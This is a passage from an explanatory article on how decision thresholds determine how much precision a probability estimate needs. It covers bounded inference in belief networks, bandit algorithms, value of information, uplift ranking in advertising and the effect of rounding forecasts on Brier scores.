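| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.50 |
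| Second | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 to 0.89 | 0.15 |

If the threshold is 0.6, the computer can stop after the second case, because the probability is at least 0.65 whatever the remaining cases contain. A threshold of 0.7 would require the third case, and a threshold of 0.4 only the first. Once the computer has the weights, it can calculate the width of the bounds at each stage, but it has to solve the cases to find where the bounds lie.

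Horvitz and colleagues tried the method on a network of 37 variables for intensive-care medicine. Fixing five of the variables produced 108 cases, which took about five seconds each, so an exact answer took about nine minutes. The bounds narrowed roughly exponentially, mostly early on. The method also works when new observations arrive before the computer has finished with the old ones. In one test, four observations arrived in turn, each after the computer had solved only 40 cases. When this happens, the computer must also bound the weights, which makes the final bounds wider.

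How much work the method saves depends on how unequal the weights are. Fixing 15 yes-or-no variables gives 32,768 cases. If the cases have equal weight, solving 1,941 of them still leaves bounds 0.94 wide. If each variable independently has a 75% chance of being "yes", the heaviest 1,941 cases hold 69% of the weight, so solving them leaves bounds only 0.31 wide. Even with equal weights, the method can stop early. If the answer in every case were 0.9, the lower bound would reach a threshold of 0.6 after two-thirds of the cases.

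The loops can usually be broken in more than one way. Two calculations that break them differently can run side by side, and the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds are both valid. In the tests by Horvitz and colleagues, the benefit of the second calculation did not justify the extra computation.

### The cost of delay

An emergency may not allow time to finish the calculation. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe while a computer refines the probability of a condition that is costly to treat. The probability becomes steadily more precise, but the answer's value to the patient rises at first and then falls, because waiting does harm. If the patient suddenly gets worse, a method that gives a rougher answer sooner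 can become the better choice.

The best time to stop is when another second of calculation gains exactly as much as a second of delay costs. In one of the models in Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, the expected value of the result after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of refinement, and each second of delay costs c. The best stopping time is then:

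t = ln(k / c) / k

With k = 0.1 and a cost of 0.04 per second, the computer should run for 9.2 seconds. Doubling the cost to 0.08 cuts this to 2.2 seconds, and at 0.1 or more the computer should not start. The smooth curve describes what to expect before the calculation begins. In a particular threshold decision, more precision has no value once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, so the computer should stop then even if the formula gives a longer time.

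### Sampling to rank and sampling to sort

Bounds from samples narrow slowly. The typical error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. Telling apart two values that differ by d takes a number of trials roughly proportional to 1/d².

Suppose four treatments have success rates of 0.80, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.30, but the researchers don't know these rates. They can use earlier results to choose which treatment to try next. The table compares the difficulty of several tasks by adding up 1/d² over the differences d that matter in each.

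| Task | Differences that matter | Sum of 1/d² |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best treatment | 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.50 | 77 |
| Sort all four into those above and below 0.45 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.14, 0.15 | 148 |
| Sort all four into those above and below 0.595 | 0.205, 0.005, 0.005, 0.295 | 80,000 |
| Find one treatment above 0.45 | 0.35 | 8 |
| Show that none reaches 0.85 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.26, 0.55 | 434 |

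For the first task, the differences are the best treatment's lead over the second best and every other treatment's distance from the best. For the other tasks, they are distances from the threshold.

To estimate the number of trials, researchers have to multiply the sums by log(1/δ), where δ is the probability of error they will accept, and by a constant that depends on how noisy the results are. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 6.9, so it takes about 2.3 times as many trials, while moving the threshold from 0.45 to 0.595 takes about 540 times as many.

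*An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares finding the best few options to a contest and sorting by a threshold to an exam. A contest is difficult when the leaders are close together, and an exam is difficult when candidates are close to the pass mark. The small gap between the treatments with rates of 0.60 and 0.59 hardly affects a contest that the 0.80 treatment wins easily. But if the pass mark is 0.595, the researchers have to work out which side of it each of those two treatments is on.

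Determining which side of the threshold a very close treatment falls on is rarely worth the effort, because accepting it and rejecting it are almost equally good. Locatelli and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, ε. Mistakes about options within ε of the threshold don't count, and each difference in the sum grows by ε. A tolerance of 0.05 reduces the sum for the 0.595 threshold from 80,000 to about 685.

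Their algorithm, APT, tries each option once and then always picks the option with the smallest value of:

√(number of trials so far) × (observed distance from the threshold + ε)

Suppose the threshold is 0.45 and ε is 0. An option with an average of 0.80 after 4 trials scores 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, and one with an average of 0.60 after 16 trials scores 4 × 0.15 = 0.60. The second option gets the next trial because its score is lower, even though it has had four times as many trials. Researchers can stop APT whenever they like and accept every option whose average is at or above the threshold.

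Locatelli and colleagues prove two bounds on the probability of a mistake with a fixed budget of T trials. Both depend on H, the sum in the table. Theorem 1 shows that no algorithm can keep this probability below roughly e^(−3T/H) on every problem with the same differences, even if it knows how far each option is from the threshold. Theorem 2 shows that APT's probability of a mistake is at most about e^(−T/(64R²H)), where R measures the noise. Both formulas omit terms that matter less as T grows. Their constants are far apart, but both bounds fall exponentially with T/H, so H is the right measure of difficulty.

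In these theorems, misplacing any option counts as a failure, no matter how many are misplaced. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead presents an algorithm, LSA, to minimise the expected number of misplaced options. This suits an organisation that would accept an error on one borderline case to get the others right.

### The cost of finding the best

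Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed in 2004 that the number of trials needed to find the best option grows at least in proportion to H × log(1/δ). The later algorithms Exponential-Gap Elimination and lil'UCB came close to this minimum, and Track-and-Stop needs the fewest possible trials in the limit as δ approaches zero. These results left open exactly how many trials it takes to learn how far each option is behind the best, which researchers don't know in advance.

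Chen and Li conjectured an answer in 2016, and two teams proved it in September 2026: Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, and Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, who also verified their main theorems with the proof checker Lean 4. For results with normally distributed noise, the lowest achievable number of trials is within a constant factor of:

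H × (log(1/δ) + gap entropy)

Here H leaves out the best option's term, so for the four treatments it is 52 instead of 77. To calculate the gap entropy, the analyst groups the rivals so that the gaps in each group differ by a factor of at most two. The entropy is zero if all the rivals are in one group, and it is largest when several groups contribute equally to H.

For example, suppose 16 rivals trail the best option by 0.5, four trail by 0.25 and one trails by 0.125. Each group contributes 64 to H. If the researchers divide the permitted error equally among the three groups, each gets δ/3, and the factor log(1/δ) becomes log(3/δ). The increase, log 3 or about 1.1, is the gap entropy. With δ at 5%, the factor rises from 3.0 to 4.1. For the four treatments, the gap entropy is only about 0.27.

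The formula gives the number of trials required by an algorithm that is tuned to the problem but must still be reliable on every other problem. Both teams also give a single algorithm that needs no tuning. It may take extra trials, and how many depends only on the gap between the best option and its closest rival.

### Finding one that is good enough

Simon's satisficer needs to find only one acceptable option, which can take far fewer trials. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies the task of finding one option above a known threshold or reporting that none exists. When δ is very small, the number of trials needed depends mainly on how far the best option is above the threshold, which is why the table gives only 8 for this task.

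That figure leaves out the search for the option that is comfortably above the threshold. In Li and Cheung's formula, the search adds about 60 for the four treatments, before logarithmic factors, but this term isn't multiplied by log(1/δ). The advantage over finding the best option is therefore greatest when the researchers need to be very sure. If no option qualifies, there is no shortcut, because they have to show that every option is below the threshold.

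The SEE algorithm in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025) was already nearly optimal when one option qualifies or none does. Li and Cheung extend this result to cases where several options qualify, with an algorithm called PSEEB. The number of trials it needs (Theorem 3) matches their lower bound (Theorem 1) up to logarithmic factors. They also warn against treating the threshold as one more option and running an algorithm that finds the best, since this uses trials on comparisons the task doesn't require.

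### How far an input can move

An analyst can also start from the decision instead of from bounds on an input. The analyst finds the range of input values over which the decision stays the same, then asks whether the input could plausibly lie outside that range.

Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of them. The test also gives a false alarm in some share f of healthy patients, which the analyst puts at 0.1. After a positive result:

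probability of disease = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8f)

The formula gives 0.69 when f is 0.1 and 0.5 when f is 0.225. If the treatment threshold is 0.5, the doctor should therefore treat a patient who tests positive as long as the false-alarm rate is below 22.5%, and doesn't need to find out whether it is 8% or 12%.

Van der Gaag and Coupé developed this method for belief networks in general. In an ordinary network, the output probability is one linear function of the input divided by another, as it is here. It therefore either always rises or always falls as the input increases, so it crosses each threshold at most once.

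Charitos and van der Gaag (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks*, a 2006 paper, extend the method to networks that follow a patient from day to day. Their network estimates the probability that a patient on a ventilator has pneumonia. They give two examples from a patient's fourth day:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Chance of a high white-cell count with pneumonia | Chance of a low temperature without pneumonia, on antibiotics |
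| Value used | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.134 | 0.278 |
| Order more tests if the probability is between | 0.12 and 0.64 | 0.34 and 0.88 |
| Decision | More tests | No treatment |
| Decision stays the same for inputs between | 0.676 and 1 | 0.092 and 0.434 |

In the first example, the decision would change if the input were too high by just 0.024, so the hospital should check it carefully. An error in the other direction wouldn't matter, however large. In the second example, the input could more than double without changing the decision.

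A day-to-day network uses the same input each day, so as the input changes, the output can rise and fall and cross a threshold several times. The safe values may then form several separate ranges. In the second example, the doctor should order more tests if the input is below 0.092 or somewhat above 0.434.

Checking inputs one at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. In the example with a 20% disease rate, the decision holds for any false-alarm rate below 22.5%, and if that rate is 10%, it holds for any disease rate above 10%. But with a disease rate of 12% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, both within those limits, the probability of disease after a positive result is only 38%, which changes the decision. Charitos and van der Gaag therefore also map the combinations of two inputs that lead to the same decision.

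Someone who knows the decision threshold can sometimes decide without knowing an uncertain input. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) compares two models for detecting whether someone has tampered with a device, one with 10 devices in the initial pool and the other with 20. The models lead to the same decision for any threshold above about 0.259, so an inspector with a higher threshold doesn't need to know which model is right.

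### Evidence about the state

Making a probability more precise is different from finding out which state is true. Suppose the doctor knows that the probability of disease is exactly 0.6, well above the action threshold of 0.1. If no test is available, the doctor should treat. The probability can't be made more precise, but 40% of these patients are healthy, and each loses 1 from unnecessary treatment. A perfect test would spare them that loss, so it would be worth up to 0.4 per patient.

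This figure is the expected value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the true state before acting. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give a formula for choices between two actions. In the notation of the treatment example, it is:

value of perfect information = the smaller of p · B and (1 − p) · H

The first term is the expected loss from leaving sick patients untreated, and the second is the expected loss from treating healthy ones. With B = 9 and H = 1, the value reaches its maximum of 0.9 at the action threshold. No real test can be worth more than perfect information, so if every available test costs more than 0.9, the doctor should decide without testing.

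Most tests are imperfect. Suppose one detects 99% of sick patients, clears 95% of healthy ones, and has risks and costs equivalent to a loss of 0.05. If the doctor treats only the patients who test positive:

testing first = p × 0.99 × 9 − (1 − p) × 0.05 × 1 − 0.05

At a probability of 0.6, this is 5.28, compared with 5 for treating everyone. Comparing it with treating nobody and with treating everyone gives the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer derived in 1980:

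| Probability of disease | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.011, the testing threshold | Neither test nor treat |
| 0.011 to 0.865 | Test, and treat if positive |
| Above 0.865, the test-treatment threshold | Treat without testing |

A test can make a precise probability unnecessary. Without a test, bounds of 0.05 to 0.5 are too wide to decide whether to treat, because they include the action threshold. The same bounds are enough when the test is available, because testing is the best policy throughout that range.

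### Tests that cannot change the decision

A test is worth paying for only if some result would change what the doctor does. Suppose the only test available detects 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. A patient with a 60% probability of disease who tests negative still has a 14% probability. This is above the 10% threshold for treatment, so the doctor should treat whatever the result, and the test is useless for this patient.

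*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) finds a similar pattern for very small amounts of information. Such information is worth most to someone whose belief is at the point where the decision changes. It is usually worth nothing to someone whose belief is far from that point, and the exception is a rare signal strong enough to reverse the decision by itself.

Two tests that are worthless separately may be valuable together, so judging tests one at a time can be a mistake. If two of the 90% tests err independently and both are negative, the probability of disease falls to about 1.8%. Giving both tests and withholding treatment only when both are negative gains 0.27 per patient, before the cost of the tests. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) calculates the value of a larger set of tests from the chance that their combined evidence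 crosses the threshold. It expresses each result's effect as a number that can be added to the others, and approximates the distribution of the total with a normal curve.

Fletcher and Stevenson apply the value of information to reading through search results, for example to check whether an earlier document would make a patent invalid. One such document settles the question. Suppose a wrong decision costs £10,000 either way and reading each document costs £100. The chance that an invalidating document exists starts at 50%, and if one exists, each document read has a 30% chance of revealing it. If the first five documents reveal nothing, the chance that one exists falls to 14%.

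Their rule multiplies the chance that the next document is decisive, 4.3%, by the value of perfect information, £1,439, to get £62, so under the rule the searcher should stop. But both numbers already include the doubt about whether an invalidating document exists, so multiplying them counts that doubt twice. A decisive document would save the full £10,000, so the sixth document is worth 4.3% of that, or about £430. With this correction, the searcher should read up to ten documents instead of five. In experiments on patent searches and medical reviews, Fletcher and Stevenson's rules still generally gave better results, after costs, than existing methods that aim to find a fixed share of the relevant documents.

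### Would the decision survive?

Same-decision probability is the chance that a decision would stay the same after further observations. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, group it with sensitivity analysis because both help people judge whether they are ready to decide. Sensitivity analysis instead tests whether errors in the inputs would change the decision.

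*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) gives an example with four sensors that detect intruders. The probability of an intrusion starts at 0.5, and the guard acts if it rises above 0.55. The first two sensors are each right 55% of the time, the third 60% and the fourth 65%.

| Sensors read so far, all positive | Probability of an intrusion | Chance that the other two would leave the decision unchanged |
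|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.60 | 53% |
| Third and fourth | 0.74 | 100% |

Under the threshold rule, the decision is to act in both rows. In the first, that decision stays the same only if the fourth sensor is also positive. In the second, the two unread sensors are too weak to reverse the decision even if both are negative, so reading them would waste effort.

A decision can be more likely to stay the same even when the probability is closer to the threshold. Chen and colleagues describe two other networks with a threshold of 0.5. In one, the probability is 0.775 and the decision has a 78% chance of staying the same. In the other, the probability is 0.599, but the decision is certain to stay the same because the remaining sensors are too weak to change it.

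Same-decision probability can be sensitive to the exact threshold, a problem Renooij (2018) studies in *Same-Decision Probability*. If the guard's threshold were 0.54 instead of 0.55, the 53% in the table would rise to 76%, because a positive third sensor and a negative fourth give a probability of 0.547, which lies between the two thresholds.

The measure is also hard to compute because it may require considering every combination of future results. Chen and colleagues' exact algorithm handled artificial networks with up to 100 variables.

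Extra observations are worthless for a decision they cannot change, but they may be worth their cost if there is even a small chance that they will change it. After eight fruitless documents, a ninth has a 1.6% chance of changing the patent searcher's decision. That change would save £10,000, so the ninth document is worth about £160 and costs only £100.

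## What experiments show about the value of precision

Researchers have tested the value of precise probabilities by adding errors to them or rounding them, then measuring how much worse the results become. Some found that large errors do little harm, while others found that even mild rounding makes the results worse. The arithmetic of a single decision explains much of the difference between these findings.

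### The cost of a wrong choice

For the doctor in earlier sections, treating gains p · B − (1 − p) · H compared with not treating. The action threshold, t, is H / (B + H), so H equals (B + H) · t, and the gain simplifies to (B + H) · (p − t). A doctor who makes the wrong choice loses this amount, whichever way the mistake goes:

loss from a wrong choice = (B + H) × distance between p and t

With a benefit of 9, a harm of 1 and a threshold of 0.1:

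| True probability of disease | Right choice | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Do not treat | 0.8 |
| 0.09 | Do not treat | 0.1 |
| 0.12 | Treat | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | Treat | 5 |

An error in estimating p does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Small errors do this only for patients whose true probability is close to the threshold, and a wrong choice does the least harm to those patients.

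Suppose every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common among the doctor's patients, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average loss is then about 0.002 per patient. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.04 raises the average loss to about 0.008, four times as much, because about twice as many patients get the wrong treatment and the average loss from each mistake also about doubles.

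*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weighting to compare models that decide which customers should receive an offer. It weights each wrong choice by the gap between the offer's true effect on that customer and the smallest effect that would justify the offer.

### Noisy probabilities in medical diagnosis

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a 1996 paper, tested how much accuracy a diagnostic network loses when its probabilities are wrong. They took three belief networks for liver and bile diseases from a larger medical knowledge base. The smallest had two diseases and 42 variables, and the largest had four diseases and 245 variables. Each network used three kinds of probability:

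- priors, for how common each disease is
- links, for how often a disease produces a particular finding
- leaks, for how often a finding appears when nothing in the network has caused it

Henrion and colleagues added random noise to one kind of probability at a time. At the lowest of three noise levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by 10, so a probability of 0.8 might become 0.98 or 0.29. At the two higher levels, the typical factors were 100 and 1,000. They made ten noisy versions of each network for each kind of probability at each noise level. They tested these and the three original networks, 273 in all, on simulated patients in 291,200 runs.

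They measured accuracy as the average probability that a network assigned to the correct answer. Without noise, this was 0.73 when a disease was present and 0.97 when it was absent. Noise reduced accuracy only modestly, given the size of the errors. Noise in the links reduced it most and made the networks more likely to miss a disease, while noise in the leaks produced more false alarms. Accuracy fell sharply only when the leaks or priors had the highest level of noise.

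The results were this robust partly because the final probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, where even a large change in the odds has little effect on the probability. For example, halving the odds reduces a probability of 0.99 only to 0.98.

Another reason is the measure of accuracy, which is the average probability a system assigns to the truth. Henrion and colleagues compare two systems that assess a group of patients, 70% of whom have a disease. System A gives every patient a 0.7 probability of having the disease. System B gives a random half a probability of 1 and the other half 0.4. Both systems score 0.58 (the paper prints 0.56), because B's errors in the two directions cancel out.

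The errors don't cancel out when a doctor acts on them. If the treatment threshold is 0.5, a doctor using system A will treat everyone, but a doctor using system B will leave half the patients untreated, with an expected loss of 0.2 × (B + H) for each untreated patient. If the threshold is 0.1, both doctors will treat everyone and system B's noise will make no difference. The score is also linear, so it can reward exaggeration. A system that gave every patient a probability of 1 would score 0.7, more than the accurate system A.

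Henrion and colleagues didn't measure decisions, but they argued that decisions should be at least as robust as diagnoses. The example shows that a linear score can't establish this. They also warned that predictions may be more sensitive to errors than diagnoses. Their results apply only to the types of noise they tested, which excluded systematic biases in people's judgements. Their simulated patients came from the same knowledge base as the networks, so the experiment tested errors in the probabilities but largely preserved the connections between diseases and findings. They concluded that getting those connections right matters much more than getting precise probabilities.

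### Choosing whom to treat

Businesses apply a threshold rule to each customer when they decide who should see an advertisement or receive an offer. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that businesses can often choose well with poor estimates of the effect. In their example, an offer is worth sending to anyone it makes at least one percentage point more likely to buy. If the true effect on a customer is three points, an estimate of ten points still leads to the right decision.

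A business usually has plenty of data on past campaigns, but these can give biased estimates of how well its advertisements work. If it showed them mainly to likely buyers, for example, comparing those people with everyone else would overstate the advertisements' effect. Randomised experiments remove this bias, but they are expensive and often small, so their estimates have larger random errors.

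Suppose the true effect on one customer is two points, the threshold is one point, and four models produce normally distributed estimates:

| Model | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical size of error | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Slightly too low | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Much too low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Much too high | 5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | Almost 0 |

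The last model has the largest errors but makes the fewest wrong decisions about this customer. The first and third models have errors of about the same size, but the first is usually right and the third is nearly always wrong. More data would not help the third model, because its average estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold.

An upward bias can make decisions worse. If the last model added three points for customers whom the offer doesn't affect, the business would send the offer to them too. A bias improves decisions overall only if it tends to push estimates away from the threshold in the right direction. This could happen if a model overstated the effect mainly for likely buyers, who were also the people most influenced by advertising.

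A model that learns to choose treatments directly can also do better than one that first estimates their effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost report that this advantage persisted even with more than half a billion observations in a study of Spotify playlists.

### Ranking people without estimating effects

When a business can afford to advertise to only some of its customers, it needs to know whom an advertisement would influence most. Fernández-Loría and Provost tested two ways of ranking people on data from an experiment by the advertising company Criteo. The experiment had 13,979,592 users, 85% of whom were randomly assigned to the advertising group. One model estimated the advertisement's effect on each user's probability of buying. The other used only data from users outside the advertising group and estimated each user's probability of buying without the advertisement.

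The second model was better at finding the people the advertisement influenced most, although it was trained on less than a sixth as much data, none of it on how people respond to advertisements. In these data, the characteristics that predict buying also predict the effect of the advertisement, and buying is easier to predict.

In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) repeated the comparison with a different learning method and 100 random divisions of the data, each with 10 million users for training. They also tested a model of the advertisement's effect on website visits. On average, the advertisement raised the probability of buying by only about 0.1 percentage points, but all three models could find a tenth of users for whom the effect was about seven times as large. The model that predicted whether people would buy without the advertisement again ranked them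 best, although its predictions greatly overstated the effect.

Fernández-Loría and Loría give a simple condition for when a substitute like this should do better. Let ρ be the correlation between the substitute's true values and the true effects. In their model, the real variation in the substitute is λ times as large as the random error in estimating it, and the real variation in the effects is only 1/λ times as large as the error. The estimated substitute is then more closely correlated with the true effects than the estimated effects are when:

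λ × ρ > 1

For example, the correlations are 0.72 and 0.45 when λ = 2 and ρ = 0.8. With unlimited data, the errors would disappear and estimates of the effects would rank everyone correctly, but the substitute's correlation could not exceed ρ.

### When a score puts people in the wrong order

A biased score ranks people correctly if the bias is the same for everyone. If the true effects on two people are 3 and 1, adding 5 to both gives 8 and 6, so the order is unchanged. But if the bias is 0 for the first person and 3 for the second, the scores are 3 and 4, and the order is wrong. In general, the order reverses when the second person's extra bias is larger than the first person's extra effect.

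The probability of buying can rank people incorrectly even when everyone responds to an advertisement in a similar way. Fernández-Loría and Loría use a standard economic model in which people buy if their interest in a product exceeds a certain level, and the advertisement increases everyone's interest by the same amount. It changes the decisions only of people who were just below that level. In one version of this model, the advertisement multiplies everyone's odds of buying by the same factor. If it doubles them:

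| Probability of buying without the advertisement | With the advertisement | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

The effect is largest for people with about a 41% probability of buying. If everyone is below that level, people should be ranked from most to least likely to buy, and if everyone is above it, the order should be reversed. If some people are below it and others above, neither order is right. In the Criteo data, 99% of the predicted probabilities were 16% or lower, which helps explain why ranking by the probability of buying worked so well.

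The ranking can also fail when an intervention affects some people's interest more than others'. A discount meant to retain customers may appeal most to those who were likely to stay anyway, so offering it to those most likely to leave may achieve little. The ranking is also unsafe if an intervention harms most people but greatly helps a few.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how many people to treat, because the effect may be too small to justify the cost for everyone on the list. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues propose using a modest experiment to rescale the scores behind the ranking. They divide people into groups by score, measure the average effect in each group and fit a line to the results. The rescaled scores keep people in the same order but let a business see where the benefit falls below the cost.

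If costs differ between people, ranking them by effect can also be wrong. An offer that earns $10 from one customer at a cost of $9 is less profitable than one that earns $6 from another at a cost of $2.

### Learning the order directly

*Rank-Learner* (Arno, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rank people by treatment effect. The method first estimates each person's probability of receiving the treatment and their likely outcomes with and without it. It then learns from pairs of people, adjusting their scores to predict which of the two would benefit more. Errors in the first step could distort these comparisons, so the method adds a correction, which is strongest when the two people's effects seem similar.

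Arno and colleagues measured how much more the highest-ranked people benefited than the average person, and averaged the result over different cut-offs. In simulated data, where they knew the true effects, a perfect ranking would have scored 1.40.

| Method | 100 people | 250 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate outcomes with and without treatment, then subtract | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
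| Estimate effects with a correction for first-step errors | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Learn the order without a correction | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Rank-Learner | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.37 |

Rank-Learner had the highest average at every sample size, but its lead almost disappeared with 2,000 people. The version without a correction did no better than subtracting the estimated outcomes, so learning the order was not enough by itself. Arno and colleagues prove that Rank-Learner's ideal scores are also the true effects multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. In principle, then, it still learns the relative sizes of the differences between people, unless its settings approach a limit where only the order matters.

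Another experiment used Criteo data, with visits to the advertiser's website as the outcome. It trained the methods on a deliberately unrepresentative sample of 10,000 users and tested them on a million randomly assigned users. Rank-Learner scored 5.90 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and the other methods scored between 5.04 and 5.17. The results varied a good deal over the five repetitions, so Rank-Learner's lead is only suggestive.

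The method assumes that the data include everything that influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked healthier, and the data don't include how healthy patients looked, the ranking could be wrong no matter how large the sample is.

### The forecasting tournament

In these targeting problems, the person making the estimates knows what decision they are for. Forecasters often don't, because many people with different aims may use the same forecast.

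In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied whether rounding forecasts of world events makes them less accurate. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The data contain 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

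Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. A two-bin scale represents phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. A three-bin scale represents low, medium and high confidence, and a seven-bin scale represents sets of terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely".

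The table gives the increase in the Brier score for all forecasters and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year.

| Rounding | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins, narrower at the ends | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
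| Two equal bins | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The largest percentages represent small changes in score, because the superforecasters' original scores were often close to zero. For example, if a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, makes the score nearly 13 times as large but adds less than 0.005.

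The position of the bins mattered as well as their number. US intelligence guidelines from 2015 use seven bins, with narrow ones for probabilities near 0 and 100%. Rounding forecasts to these bins lost much less accuracy than rounding to seven equal bins. With equal bins, rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by an average of 86% in the two end bins but only 2% in the middle one.

Rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score across all forecasters, probably because some had been too confident. But rounding made the superforecasters' forecasts worse in every part of the probability scale.

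People without special mathematical ability also benefited from precision. More accurate forecasters, those who answered more questions, and those who had an hour of training or worked in a team could make finer distinctions. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the analysis controlled for accuracy.

The study has limits. Its forecasters were volunteers. They gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study did not compare them with people who used words from the start. The forecasts covered only 76 days on average, and the study measured their accuracy, not the quality of decisions based on them.

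### A precise figure and how easily it would change

Friedman and colleagues give an example of vague wording that may have harmed a decision. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that success was likely. Bounds of 20% to 40% would also have been imprecise, but they would have shown that failure was more likely than success.

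Some people avoid exact probabilities because they could make a guess look like a measurement. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that rounding is a poor solution because it discards information without showing how uncertain the forecaster is. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should give that figure and add how easily it would change, for example by saying that another hour's thought might raise or lower it by a factor of two.

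The second piece of information, that the forecast could move to anywhere between about 0.19 and 0.74, helps a reader decide whether to wait. A reader with a threshold of 0.1 can act immediately, because the whole range is above it. For a reader with a threshold of 0.5, another hour of thought could change the decision. If there is no time for that, this reader can still decide using the forecast of 0.37, but could not decide from the range alone.

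Lewis's advice assumes that the forecaster has a best guess. Someone who knows only that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and has no reason to prefer any value in that range, adds no evidence by reporting 0.4.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score measures how well a forecast serves people with many different thresholds. To see this, suppose that B + H is 1 for everyone. A person with threshold t then has a harm of t and a benefit of 1 − t, and acts if the forecast, q, is above t. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance:

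- If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q fails to act and loses 1 − t.
- If it doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below q acts unnecessarily and loses t.

If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, adding up these losses gives the average loss per person:

if the event happens: ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)² / 2

if it does not happen: ∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q² / 2

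In both cases, the average loss is half the Brier score. Shuford, Albert and Massengill described scoring rules this way in 1966. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) relates the Brier score and several other accuracy measures to the expected loss when the costs of mistakes vary.

The same idea gives the loss from rounding. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, only people with thresholds between p and q make the wrong choice, and each loses the difference between p and their threshold. The average loss across everyone is (q − p)² / 2. For example, if the true probability is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.4, a tenth of people choose wrongly and lose 0.05 each on average, so the average loss across everyone is 0.005.

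Rounding can therefore worsen the Brier score without affecting a particular decision. Dividing the tournament's forecasts into those above and below 50% raised the average Brier score by 31%, but it would not have changed any decision made with a threshold of exactly 50%. Only people with other thresholds could have made worse decisions. Suppose a doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% hears only that a disease is less likely than not, and takes this to mean 25%. The doctor will then treat a patient whose true risk is 5%. If treatment has a benefit of 9 for a patient with the disease and a harm of 1 for a patient without it, the expected loss from this mistake is 0.5.

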